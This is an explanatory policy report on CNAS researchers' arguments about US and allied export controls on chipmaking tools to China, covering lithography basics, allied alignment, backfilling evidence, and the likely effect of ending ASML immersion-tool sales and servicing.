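# Center for a New American Security researchers on chipmaking tool controls against China: effectiveness and costs

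## Chipmaking tools, the controls on them, and the researchers

Chipmaking tools, also called semiconductor manufacturing equipment, are the machines that make computer chips. Most of the leading toolmakers are American, Dutch or Japanese, and all three governments, led by the United States, now restrict what those firms may sell to China. According to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, the US government has been tightening its rules since 2018 to keep China from getting advanced chips or the ability to make them. One of its concerns is that the chips used for commercial artificial intelligence (AI) also have military uses.

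Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, have written since 2022 about whether controls on chipmaking tools slow China's chip industry and what those controls cost. Emily Kilcrease and Geoffrey Gertz stress that such controls last only if allies share them. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie want to end both the sale and the servicing of immersion lithography tools in China, with US pressure on allies if necessary. Much of the dispute is about what these tools can do.

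### How lithography works

A chip begins as a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. In a factory, or "fab", the wafer goes through hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, which add and remove material to form a pattern of circuits. The machines account for 70 to 80 percent of a fab's $10–20 billion cost, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A single machine costs from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million.

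The lithography tool prints the pattern by shining light onto a patterned plate called a mask. Its optics shrink the image and project it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A developing fluid then washes away part of the coating, and other machines etch the uncovered areas or deposit new material there. The fab repeats this cycle for every layer of the chip.

How fine a pattern the tool can print in one go depends mainly on its light. The standard formula is

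smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k₁ is a factor for the quality of the process, which cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion DUV tool uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. It holds a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35; in air NA cannot exceed 1. An EUV tool uses extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometers, with an NA of 0.33 in the standard model. Put k₁ at 0.3 for both and the immersion tool gets down to about 43 nanometers, the EUV tool to about 12.

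Air and glass both absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so EUV tools must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only seller of EUV tools, spent €6 billion and 17 years bringing them to market, according to IAPS's figures.

A fab without EUV tools can still use a method called multipatterning to print finer lines than the formula seems to permit. Suppose a layer needs lines 45 nanometers apart. The immersion tool in the example above cannot print lines less than about 86 nanometers apart (twice 43). So the fab prints every second line, 90 nanometers apart, etches those into the wafer, coats it again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. The second exposure has to land within a few nanometers of the right place. In a common variant, the fab prints only once, then uses extra deposition and etching to turn each printed line into two.

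Multipatterning was developed outside China, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC used it for its early "7-nanometer" chips (the number is the name of a generation and no longer measures any part of the chip). In September 2023, a 7-nanometer processor appeared in a phone from the Chinese firm Huawei. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts that China's leading chipmaker, the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), made the processor with DUV tools and multipatterning.

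Using several exposures per layer instead of one slows production and lowers yield, the share of chips that work. In an illustrative case, with numbers not taken from any fab, each exposure and the etching that follows it ruin 2 percent of the chips, independently of other exposures. A layer that needs one exposure then keeps 98 percent of its chips, and a layer that needs four keeps 0.98⁴, or about 92 percent. Over ten such layers, the yield is 0.98¹⁰, about 82 percent, with one exposure per layer and 0.98⁴⁰, about 45 percent, with four. Each wafer also passes through the lithography tool forty times instead of ten. If the tools run at equal speed, a fab using four exposures per layer gets roughly a seventh as many good chips from each hour of tool time.

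The outcome depends heavily on that 2 percent. If the fab learns to lose only 0.5 percent per exposure, the two yields become 95 and 82 percent, and most of the gap closes. The fab still needs the extra passes, though, so practice can restore yield far more easily than speed. A chipmaker in this position can make up for the lost speed by buying more tools, which is one reason people who want to slow China's chip industry care so much about how many immersion tools are in the country.

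### The toolmakers

ASML dominates lithography, though Japan's Nikon also makes immersion DUV tools. ASML depends on the German firm Zeiss for its optics, so some proposals for wider controls would include Germany.

Lithography is one of many kinds of steps in chipmaking. Among American companies, Applied Materials is strong in deposition, Lam Research in etching and deposition, and KLA in inspection and measurement. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with Applied Materials and Lam and makes the machines that coat and develop wafers. Multipatterning adds etching and deposition steps, so a fab that relies on it needs more of these companies' machines as well as more lithography tools.

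Toolmakers also earn money after the sale from servicing, which covers maintenance, spare parts, software updates and technical support. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) write in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, that China already has several hundred DUV machines. A ban on new sales would leave those machines running.

### Kinds of control

Export controls usually require exporters to apply for a license rather than banning exports outright. For the most sensitive goods, the government reviews applications with a "presumption of denial". A license requirement can therefore amount to a ban or to little more than paperwork, depending on how officials decide the applications.

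Country-wide controls apply to every buyer in a country, entity-based controls apply to named companies or factories, and end-use controls depend on what the buyer plans to make. The main US instrument for entity-based controls is the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the United States puts country-wide controls on tools that are useful only for advanced chips, and entity-based and end-use controls on a much larger set of tools that work for both old and new chips. Entity-based and end-use controls allow ordinary trade to continue, but they require the exporter to know who the buyer really is.

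These controls are simple to apply to tools shipped from the United States. For goods made abroad, the United States claims authority in two ways. First, a foreign product falls under US rules if American parts make up enough of its value, usually 25 percent, though for some goods any American content is enough. Second, under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with US technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. In 2020 Washington used this rule to stop TSMC, whose fabs rely on American tools, from making Huawei's chips.

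In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the logic to the tools themselves. Modern chipmaking tools contain chips, and practically every chip in the world comes from a fab with American equipment, so practically every chipmaking tool could fall under US rules. CSIS pointed out that in 2024 this would have held even for a tool that a Chinese firm built entirely with chips made in China.

The US government exempted 33 countries from that power, including close partners such as Japan and most EU members, as a reward for having controls that match its own. South Korea was not exempted. Chris McGuire (2025), in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that November, noted that key allies were still exempt and urged the government to suspend the exemptions until those allies fully matched US restrictions.

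### The controls from 2019 to 2026

The oldest current control on lithography is also the strictest. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block the sale of EUV tools to China, and the Dutch have never licensed one for a Chinese customer. The US government put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. But in June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV tool might be operating in China. ASML denied it, Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*.

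On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration extended export controls well beyond EUV tools. Its rules restricted advanced AI chips and many kinds of chipmaking tools, and barred American firms from knowingly supplying almost any goods or services to Chinese fabs that made advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the computing, the threshold for "advanced" was the 14/16-nanometer generation.

Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could still sell to China, so Washington turned to their governments, and the three countries reached a deal in late January 2023. Japan issued its rules in May and they took effect in July, according to the defense-policy outlet War on the Rocks. From September the Dutch required an export license for ASML's NXT:2000i and all more advanced immersion tools, and ASML warned Chinese customers not to expect those machines from 2024 on. In Senate testimony that CNAS published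 as *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity* (2024), Kilcrease described the three-country arrangement as an ad hoc coalition. The standing forum for export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has more than forty members, including Russia, and decides by consensus.

From the start, the three sets of rules did not fully match. In October 2023 the United States acted alone to restrict two older ASML immersion tools, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, on the ground that they contain some American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. The restriction applied only to "a limited number of advanced production facilities", as ASML put it in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). In September 2024 the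 Dutch government took over the licensing of both models. ASML, in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances, which suggests that the new license requirement did not work as a ban.

The last big US update came on December 2, 2024. Besides the new use of the foreign direct product rule, the Commerce Department added 140 names to the Entity List and restricted more of the tools used to make both old and new chips. It said many of these additions were meant to make multipatterning harder. Officials told CSIS that this part would have the most effect once allies adopted it too.

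For ASML's lithography tools, the rules left China in this position:

| Tool | Who in China may buy it |
|---|---|
| EUV tools | Nobody |
| Immersion DUV tools, NXT:2000i and later | Nobody, under country-wide controls |
| Immersion DUV tools, NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Most buyers, with a Dutch license; certain named companies and advanced fabs may not |

In CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), Nie, Egan and Autumn Dorsey attack the bottom row. The machines in it are far from obsolete. Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines* noted that ASML's own product brief presents a version of the NXT:1980i as a tool for multipatterning. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 to widen the tool controls and make allies adopt them, was still pending on November 26, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits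 out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

### The researchers

According to the notice in Kilcrease's *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), CNAS "does not take institutional positions on policy issues", and its publications reflect only their authors' views. The positions on immersion tools are therefore those of individual researchers, who work in two different CNAS programs.

Kilcrease directs the Energy, Economics, and Security Program, which studies how the United States can use its economic and financial power for national security. She was a deputy assistant US trade representative, and before that she worked on trade and investment at the National Security Council and on foreign investment screening at the Commerce Department. Gertz, a senior fellow in the same program, came to CNAS from the White House, where he was director for international economics, with a joint appointment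 to the National Security Council and the National Economic Council (CNAS 2024). He had also advised the State Department's bureau for cyberspace and digital policy. Both have worked in the kind of government bodies that negotiate economic measures with other countries.

Egan and Nie belong to the Technology and National Security Program, which studies competition with China over AI and other new technologies. Egan previously worked in the Australian government, where she was a director in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the first director of policy in the Office of Supply Chain Resilience, according to her CNAS biography. She was the program's deputy director when the essay on immersion tools appeared in December 2025, and a year later CNAS listed her as an adjunct senior fellow. Nie, whom CNAS now lists as Michelle Nie Duncan, is a visiting fellow who earlier worked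 on AI at UNESCO and on European competition policy with the Open Markets Institute. Dorsey was at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, when the three wrote the essay.

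## Allied alignment and why one country's controls lose force

Kilcrease published her case against acting alone within three months of the October 2022 rules, before any other country had followed the United States. She argued that American firms lead in some kinds of chipmaking tools, but if Washington stops only those firms from selling to China, Chinese fabs will still want the tools and have the money to buy them. Foreign firms that make something similar will take the orders, which is known as "backfilling". American firms would then lose revenue with little effect on China.

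She and the political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman made the case in *The Illusion of Controls*, a *Foreign Affairs* article of December 2022. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease argued that countries "cannot easily weaponize interdependence", especially in supply chains. The United States can freeze people and governments out of the financial system because so much of it runs on dollars, and many commentators thought American chip technology would work the same way. But a fab that cannot buy an etching machine from Lam Research can ask Tokyo Electron for one, while a bank without access to dollars has no comparable currency to turn to.

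A week later, in *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023), Kilcrease accepted that China could not replace the lost technology quickly. But she worried that in the long run American chokepoints would weaken and foreign firms would have strong commercial reasons to replace American suppliers. She also pointed out that a country that cuts off a supply immediately loses the ability to threaten to do so. She wanted officials to seek allied controls first on the most important chokepoints and on the tools that foreign firms could most easily replace.

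How fast a control erodes depends on the tool. The October 2022 rules covered 11 types of equipment that had no foreign substitute, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. A foreign competitor would have to develop these machines before it could sell them. CSIS says Washington acted before its allies because Chinese companies were buying tools as fast as they could, and because the US government wanted to show allies that it would bear the costs it was asking them to bear.

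Kilcrease does not reject that reasoning. In her January 2024 Senate testimony, she said that one country's controls can work for a while and are sometimes necessary to get allies to act. She cited satellite technology as an example of what happens when allies do not act. The United States restricted exports to China but Europe did not, and European firms helped China's satellite industry advance. She called this "the worst of both worlds" because the United States lost the revenue and hardly slowed China.

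The testimony also explains why even a willing ally may fail to follow the United States. Most allied governments can legally impose only the export controls agreed in multilateral forums, and have no easy way to add their own. They also have smaller staffs and less intelligence than the United States. Many disagree with Washington about how dangerous China is and how quickly to reduce their economic ties with it.

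Japan and the Netherlands followed the United States in 2023. In *Choking on Export Controls?* (July 2025), Kilcrease judged their alignment a political success because three countries had imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside the usual forums, over a problem specific to China. She credited persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and the goodwill the Biden administration had built with allies, partly through joint sanctions on Russia. But she called the agreement "a single tactical victory" and said the two allies had never matched every part of the US controls. For instance, the United States restricts its citizens from working in advanced Chinese fabs, while Japan and the Netherlands do not restrict theirs.

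Japan also had no equivalent of the Entity List, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. Japan required licenses for 23 types of technology and did not name China as a country of concern. A Japanese toolmaker could therefore often sell to a Chinese company that its American rivals could not supply. Kilcrease expects backfilling in this situation.

### What the toolmakers' sales show

In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published sales figures it had obtained from the five largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. Together they sold $38 billion of tools and services to China in 2024, up 66 percent from about $23 billion in 2022. China's share of their worldwide revenue rose from about 25 percent to 39 percent.

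These totals show that the controls did not shrink the trade. They provide little evidence of whether backfilling occurred, because American sales were growing too. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen of CSIS found that the three American companies' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate).

If foreign firms are backfilling, it should show in their sales to buyers that American firms have trouble supplying. The committee counted sales to Chinese companies that were on any of three US government lists at the time of the sale. It gave dollar figures for 2024 and the change since 2022, which can be used to calculate the 2022 amounts.

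| Sales to listed Chinese buyers | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA | about $1.8 billion | $0.79 billion |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | under $1.4 billion | $4.21 billion |

The American share of this business fell from more than half to about 16 percent. These figures overstate how far Kilcrease's prediction has come true.

ASML accounts for $2.98 billion of the $4.21 billion. It has no American competitor in lithography, so no American company loses an order when ASML sells an immersion DUV tool to a listed fab. Such a sale shows a gap between allied controls, which matters a great deal to Egan and Nie, but it is not backfilling. Tokyo Electron competes with the American firms. It sold $1.23 billion to listed buyers, while American sales fell by about $1 billion. Tokyo Electron could therefore have picked up most of what the Americans lost, but only if nearly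 all of its $1.23 billion was new business since 2022.

The lists also grew, which must account for some of the tripling in foreign sales. The memory-chip maker YMTC, a large customer of all five companies, went onto the Entity List in December 2022. A foreign firm that sold YMTC the same machines in 2022 and 2024 would therefore show a jump from zero in sales to listed companies. Only the Entity List limits exports; the other two lists restrict investment or identify companies with military ties.

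Counting sales to every company listed by February 2025, including those not yet listed at the time of the sale, gives a different result. Lam and KLA earned 20 percent of their 2024 worldwide revenue from these companies, and ASML and Tokyo Electron earned 19 percent. American firms had lost business with buyers already on the lists, but they were selling heavily to others that the government had not yet listed. If those newer buyers were fronts for the older ones, the sales were a form of diversion. The "lost revenue" in Kilcrease's argument was therefore small for Lam and KLA in 2024, at least compared with what they were still selling.

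Stockpiling may also have raised sales to China. Some of the toolmakers told the committee that they had shipped Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022 to fill the gap when customers outside China cut their spending in 2023. The committee's figures are consistent with this, since they imply that the five firms' revenue outside China fell from roughly $69 billion to $59 billion. Allen adds that Chinese fabs also bought early because they expected tighter controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" all they had bought. If many of those machines were still in storage, the 2024 figures reflect fear of future rules more than how well the existing ones worked. In early 2025 ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to listed buyers dropped below their 2024 level but stayed above their 2022 level.

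Sales figures cannot show what American firms would have sold without the controls. The best evidence is a New York Federal Reserve study of April 2024, which compared companies before and after the US government put their Chinese customers on its lists and found that non-US suppliers' revenue and profits rose. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS study, rely on this result and on interviews with toolmakers, several of which said that foreign rivals were replacing American machines in Chinese fabs. The Federal Reserve result does not have the CSIS study's conflicts of interest: Applied Materials and another American toolmaker, Onto Innovation, paid for the CSIS study, and the companies interviewed had an obvious interest in the answer.

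Backfilling is probably real, but the Select Committee's headline numbers make it look several times larger than it could have been. Kilcrease's conclusion that China loses little is weaker. Dollar totals don't distinguish old machines from new ones, and the committee itself found that China's capacity to make advanced logic chips had grown only slightly since 2020.

### Reaching foreign firms without their governments

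US rules often apply to foreign firms too, contrary to an assumption in Kilcrease's argument. If the foreign direct product rule lets Washington forbid a sale by Tokyo Electron, nobody is left to fill the orders that American firms must refuse, and allied consent seems optional.

Thomas Krueger, an adjunct fellow in Kilcrease's program, came close to this view in October 2023, when the United States extended its authority to some ASML tools that the Dutch did not control. In a CNAS press note (2023), he said the step would "help level the playing field somewhat". He assumed that the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to it, and guessed that the Dutch might prefer to have Beijing blame Washington. The Dutch government took the licensing back within a year, so any such preference did not last.

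In the same note Paul Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, warned about incentives for global companies "to de-Americanize supply chains". The rule on American content can create such an incentive. If a Japanese machine contains controlled American parts worth 26 percent of its price, and the threshold is 25 percent, the maker needs a US license to ship it to China. If the maker gets down to 24 percent by replacing one American pump with a Japanese one, it no longer needs the license. The Chinese fab still gets its tool, and the American pump maker loses sales, perhaps on every machine of that model, including those sold outside China.

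One industry source told Reinsch and colleagues that a Japanese toolmaker was doing this and advertising its products as free of US jurisdiction. The source thought the practice was widespread. This evidence is thin because it comes from one unnamed person, in a study that American toolmakers funded.

Allen has better evidence, from American companies. He compared the three big American toolmakers' sales to China with US exports to China in the same category. In 2016 the two were nearly equal. By 2021 sales were 1.6 times exports, and by 2024 they were 3.1 times, so only about a third of the machines by value were shipped from the United States. People in the industry told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way around controls that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. More recently, they said, Chinese customers had started to demand that suppliers ship from elsewhere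 and remove US citizens from their supply chains.

Allen does not conclude that Washington should hold back, because he expects China to try to replace American suppliers whatever Washington does. Half measures, he argues, therefore bring nearly all the costs of strict controls and few of the benefits. He notes that YMTC had more than 800 people working to replace its American suppliers in 2019 because it feared future controls, though no significant US control yet applied to the company. Reinsch and colleagues, writing for the same think tank in the same month, recommended limiting further unilateral controls and offering allies new incentives to join.

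The December 2024 extension of the foreign direct product rule, which came just after both studies, makes the objection to Kilcrease much stronger. The extension covers tools because of the chips inside them, so replacing an American pump no longer helps a toolmaker avoid the rule. In theory, the United States could now stop nearly all backfilling by itself.

The remaining obstacle is political. Washington exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the rule. While the rule was still under discussion, foreign governments reportedly said they would not help enforce a broader version, according to Reinsch and colleagues. Without that help, US officials would have to police shipments that never touch American territory. CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc, is a Cold War precedent. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study in the *Texas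 National Security Review*, recounts how Washington grew frustrated with allies' enforcement and imposed its own controls on them, which caused a series of political crises. CoCom also operated in conditions that favored cooperation far more than today's do.

The Select Committee would take the risk. It recommends first offering allies incentives such as lower tariffs, then applying the foreign direct product rule to their toolmakers if the allies still do not match US controls. The MATCH Act follows a similar sequence.

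### Economic security agreements

In *A World Safe for Prosperity* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Kilcrease and Gertz instead call for "economic security agreements", in which close partners align their export controls and investment restrictions and lower trade barriers to one another in key sectors. CNAS's *Launch Economic Security Agreements* (2025) argues that better access to partners' markets should make up for some of what companies lose in China. It also recommends that Congress renew the law that gave trade deals a fast-track vote until it expired in 2021, so that the US can offer binding terms.

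The paper suggests starting with Britain, Australia and Japan. Of these, only Japan is a major producer of chipmaking tools. A binding deal with Europe would come later, because authority there is divided between the European Commission and 27 member states. This is a serious weakness for lithography controls. The Dutch government decides what ASML may ship to China, but the European Union negotiates tariffs and market access for all its members, so the Dutch government would make the concession and the EU would receive the reward.

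Kilcrease and Gertz gave the most detailed version of the idea in *Economic Security in North America* (2025), their comments to the US Trade Representative on the review of the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. Kilcrease told a hearing that each country would keep strong domestic powers over exports and foreign investment, give the others faster licensing or exemptions, and join in common tariffs on China. No supranational body would make their decisions. The domestic powers would address the problem she had described to the Senate in 2024, that allies often lack the legal power to do what Washington asks.

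The Trump administration took a blunter approach in its trade deal with Malaysia. When the United States restricts imports from a third country on security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia "shall adopt or maintain" a measure of equivalent effect, according to the text in IELP Blog's *Comparing the Economic and National Security Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026). The deals with Malaysia and Cambodia also cover export controls. Gertz, in *The Case for Bringing Economic Security Priorities into U.S. Trade Agreements*, welcomed the formal commitments but doubted that they would work. He asked what would happen if Washington requested an export control and Malaysia replied that it had no law under which to impose one. He proposed that partners first pass the necessary laws and then consult on particular measures, without promising in advance to adopt them.

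Malaysia soon gave him another reason for doubt. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of the administration's tariffs did not authorize them. On March 16 a Malaysian minister declared the trade deal "null and void", then appeared to back away the next day, according to Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*. The deal's security clauses did not depend on that law and arguably survive, but a partner that signed under threat of tariffs has less reason to honor them once the threat weakens.

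In *Getting U.S. Trade Deals To Spur Economic Security Co-Operation* (2026), Gertz wrote that a binding promise in a trade deal provides "no guarantee of on-the-ground policy alignment". His own design would not guarantee alignment either. It would give allies the legal power to match a US control and a reason to consider it, but the Dutch government could still refuse.

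## Whether ending immersion tool sales and servicing would slow China

In a December 2025 CNAS essay, Nie, Dorsey and Egan argue that losing both new immersion tools and servicing for old ones would keep China from making AI chips at scale. Assuming the Dutch government agreed to end both, this would work only if the tools can make AI chips in useful numbers, current rules let China buy them, the machines already in China depend on ASML, and China cannot build its own tools soon.

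### How many AI chips the tools can make

The three authors accept that multipatterning lowers yields and raises costs, and that the chips it produces are worse than the best American ones, but they argue that computing power also depends on how many chips a country has. According to McGuire's *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), China's best AI chip had about 20 percent of the processing power of the best American one in November 2025, and the published plans of Huawei and Nvidia imply 4 percent by the end of 2027. To match 100,000 of the best American chips, a Chinese company would need 500,000 of China's best at 20 percent and 2.5 million at 4 percent. In practice it would need more, because chips in a larger cluster spend more time waiting for data from one another. It would also need more electricity, though the three authors point out that China is building new energy sources ten times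 faster than the United States.

In their American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres cite a Huawei target of 1.6 million logic dies for 2026. A die is one piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and an AI accelerator can contain several. At two dies each, the target would give Huawei 800,000 accelerators, equivalent to 160,000 top American chips at McGuire's 20 percent estimate or 32,000 at his 4 percent estimate. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's capacity at 1 to 2 percent of that of the US-led chip industry. Chinese AI labs would gladly use these chips, but the chips would not "close the compute gap", the danger raised in the CNAS essay. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 accelerators in 2025, but most of them used stockpiled wafers made by TSMC, so those shipments are a poor guide to what Chinese fabs can do.

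AI chips are harder to produce than phone chips because they are larger. In a simple model, the yield, or share of good dies, is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die in square centimeters. If D is 0.25, the yield is 78 percent for a phone chip of 1 square centimeter and 22 percent for an AI die of 6 square centimeters. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest process, which relies on DUV tools. TechInsights judged the process good enough for phones but expected low yields to rule it out for large data-center chips. SMIC may use it for AI chips anyway. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometer process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and has a yield as low as 20 percent, and they expect Chinese companies to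 absorb the loss.

Fedasiuk and Torres also estimate how much the tools can print. An immersion tool of the NXT:1980i family handles at least 275 wafers an hour, or about 2.4 million passes a year running nonstop. A 7-nanometer chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and a dozen or so critical layers need two to four exposures each, so a wafer needs roughly 100 passes. If 80 large AI dies fit on a wafer and 20 percent of them work, Huawei's 1.6 million dies require 100,000 wafers, or 10 million passes. Four or five machines could do that at full speed, or about 17 at a quarter of full speed.

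Fedasiuk and Torres treat such numbers as a reason for alarm, but the numbers also weaken the case that a sales ban would have an effect soon. China already has far more than 17 immersion tools, so something other than the total number of tools must be limiting production. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited 7-nanometer capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. According to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Huawei admitted in September that its supply could not keep up with demand. The cause could be poor yields, or a lack of the etching and inspection machines that American firms may no longer sell to advanced fabs. Fedasiuk and Torres list memory and packaging as further bottlenecks. Lithography could still be the cause if most of the immersion tools are in fabs that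 make older chips.

A sales ban matters more if China makes chips at a larger scale. Matching a million top American chips at the 4 percent ratio would take 25 million Chinese accelerators, or 50 million dies. On the same assumptions, printing the dies would occupy about 130 machines at full speed, or more than 500 at a quarter of that speed.

### How the tools reach advanced fabs

The CNAS researchers overstate China's access to older immersion tools when they call it "unchecked". These tools need a Dutch license, though most Chinese companies can get one. The rest are banned from buying the tools but can still get access to them in two ways.

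A company on the Entity List can have affiliates that are not on it. McGuire names unlisted fabs tied to Huawei, some of them across the street from listed ones. He also names new SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that publicly make 28-nanometer chips but, he says, are working on chips well below that size. Even some listed SMIC subsidiaries face looser licensing than their parent. He describes a company called GTX as a front for a listed research center. McGuire worked on export controls in government and may well know more than he can publish, but he gives no sources for these cases.

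A fab can also use machines bought before the rules changed or for another purpose. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the same House hearing that Chinese firms buy the NXT:1980i to make older chips, then stockpile it or move it to advanced lines. In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) adds that every Huawei AI chip depends on ASML's immersion tools. The same machine prints 28-nanometer and 7-nanometer chips, so a machine licensed through an honest application can still end up in a 7-nanometer fab.

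To show the scale of the sales, the CNAS researchers say that ASML sold 70 percent of its immersion systems to Chinese buyers in 2024. ASML shipped 129 immersion systems worldwide that year, according to its annual report, and McGuire, citing the House Select Committee, says China bought 90, which is about 70 percent. Fedasiuk and Torres give the same percentage, but they took it from the CNAS essay, so their report does not confirm it.

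2024 was an unusual year, though. China had bought only 15 to 20 of these machines a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire, and in 2024 it was buying ahead of expected controls. By the second quarter of 2026, China's share of ASML's system sales had dropped to 14 percent, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). That share is measured by value, and the total includes expensive EUV tools that China cannot buy, so it would be lower than China's share of immersion sales in any year. Even so, a ban passed in 2024 would have blocked the sale of many more machines than one passed now. The 70 percent figure also covers every Chinese buyer, including fabs that make only older chips, so it doesn't measure how many machines ended up on advanced lines.

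Under a country-wide ban, any immersion tool newly arrived in China would be a violation, whoever owned it, so there would be no need to guess about buyers. Fedasiuk and Torres would define the banned machines by what they can do, using measurable properties such as wavelength, aperture and how accurately they line up one exposure on another. They acknowledge that China might buy the parts separately and assemble them, but argue that assembly is much harder than buying a finished machine and that Congress can extend the controls to parts later.

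All of these rules need people to enforce them. In the January 2024 testimony that CNAS published, Kilcrease, speaking for herself, asked Congress for a larger budget for the Bureau of Industry and Security because its mandate had grown well beyond its old task of limiting the spread of weapons. She named no sum, but wanted money for planning, outreach to allies and an office to measure whether controls work. The Treasury had such an office for sanctions, but nobody did this for export controls. She also asked for a study of how country-wide controls on commercial technology would affect American competitiveness and whether allies would support them. McGuire also wants more money for the bureau, but mainly to catch violations by adding technical experts, making hiring more flexible and improving access to classified systems.

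### What happens if ASML's engineers stop coming

A sales ban does not affect the machines already in China. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous author who reports 30 years in lithography, puts the number of immersion tools operating there at about 350. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, says in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) that China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024. If these are immersion tools, the total is consistent with McGuire's figures of 30 to 40 for 2021 and 2022 combined and 90 for 2024, which would leave 50 to 60 for 2023.

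Nie, Dorsey and Egan write in the CNAS essay that these machines may last as long as 30 years with specialized maintenance that only ASML can provide. Without it, they say, China's fleet would degrade significantly "in just a year". They base the timing on one unnamed expert in chip manufacturing, who told them that the machines need maintenance from ASML about every six months. They are therefore claiming that a fleet of several hundred machines would degrade significantly after missing about two visits. The American Enterprise Institute report repeats the six-month figure, again citing CNAS.

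McGuire agrees that a cutoff would probably degrade China's advanced production. He told Congress that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML, but he did not say how fast production would degrade.

The October 2022 rules already imposed a similar cutoff by making American toolmakers stop all maintenance, on site and remote, at advanced Chinese fabs. Three years later, by McGuire's own account, those fabs were still operating and had expanded and improved their yields. He credits tools and servicing from companies in allied countries, which is plausible because a Japanese firm can replace an American etching machine that breaks down. No company outside China could replace ASML's machines in this way if the allies acted together. Still, the American machines did not all fail within a year, which should lower confidence in a one-year estimate for ASML's.

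Chinese fabs stockpiled spare parts as well as machines, according to CSIS. Machines still in crates can supply parts for machines in use. The AI Futures Project describes networks of middlemen who buy ASML suppliers' components second-hand, and a team of about 100 recent graduates who take components apart to copy them. Both serve China's EUV project but would also help with repairs.

The CNAS essay gives no failure rate, so the rates used here are hypothetical. If each missed service visit put 10 percent of the working machines out of action, 350 machines would fall to about 284 after a year. At 30 percent, about 170 would be left. On the earlier assumptions, either number would be enough to meet Huawei's present target if Beijing gave AI chips priority over everything else. A loss of accuracy could do more harm than breakdowns, because multipatterning depends on precise alignment. A machine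 that has drifted slightly may still print 28-nanometer chips but ruin 7-nanometer ones. China would then keep its most accurate machines for AI chips, and makers of ordinary chips would bear much of the loss.

The CNAS researchers and McGuire both think past violations provide a legal basis for a cutoff, since advanced Chinese fabs have probably obtained equipment illegally or made chips for banned customers. McGuire proposes that the Commerce Department presume every listed advanced fab has committed such violations and require a license for anyone, including a foreign company, to service machines there. ASML could still service machines at unlisted fabs, where much of the diversion supposedly starts. Fedasiuk and Torres would avoid that gap by restricting the servicing of any machine in China that can make near-frontier chips.

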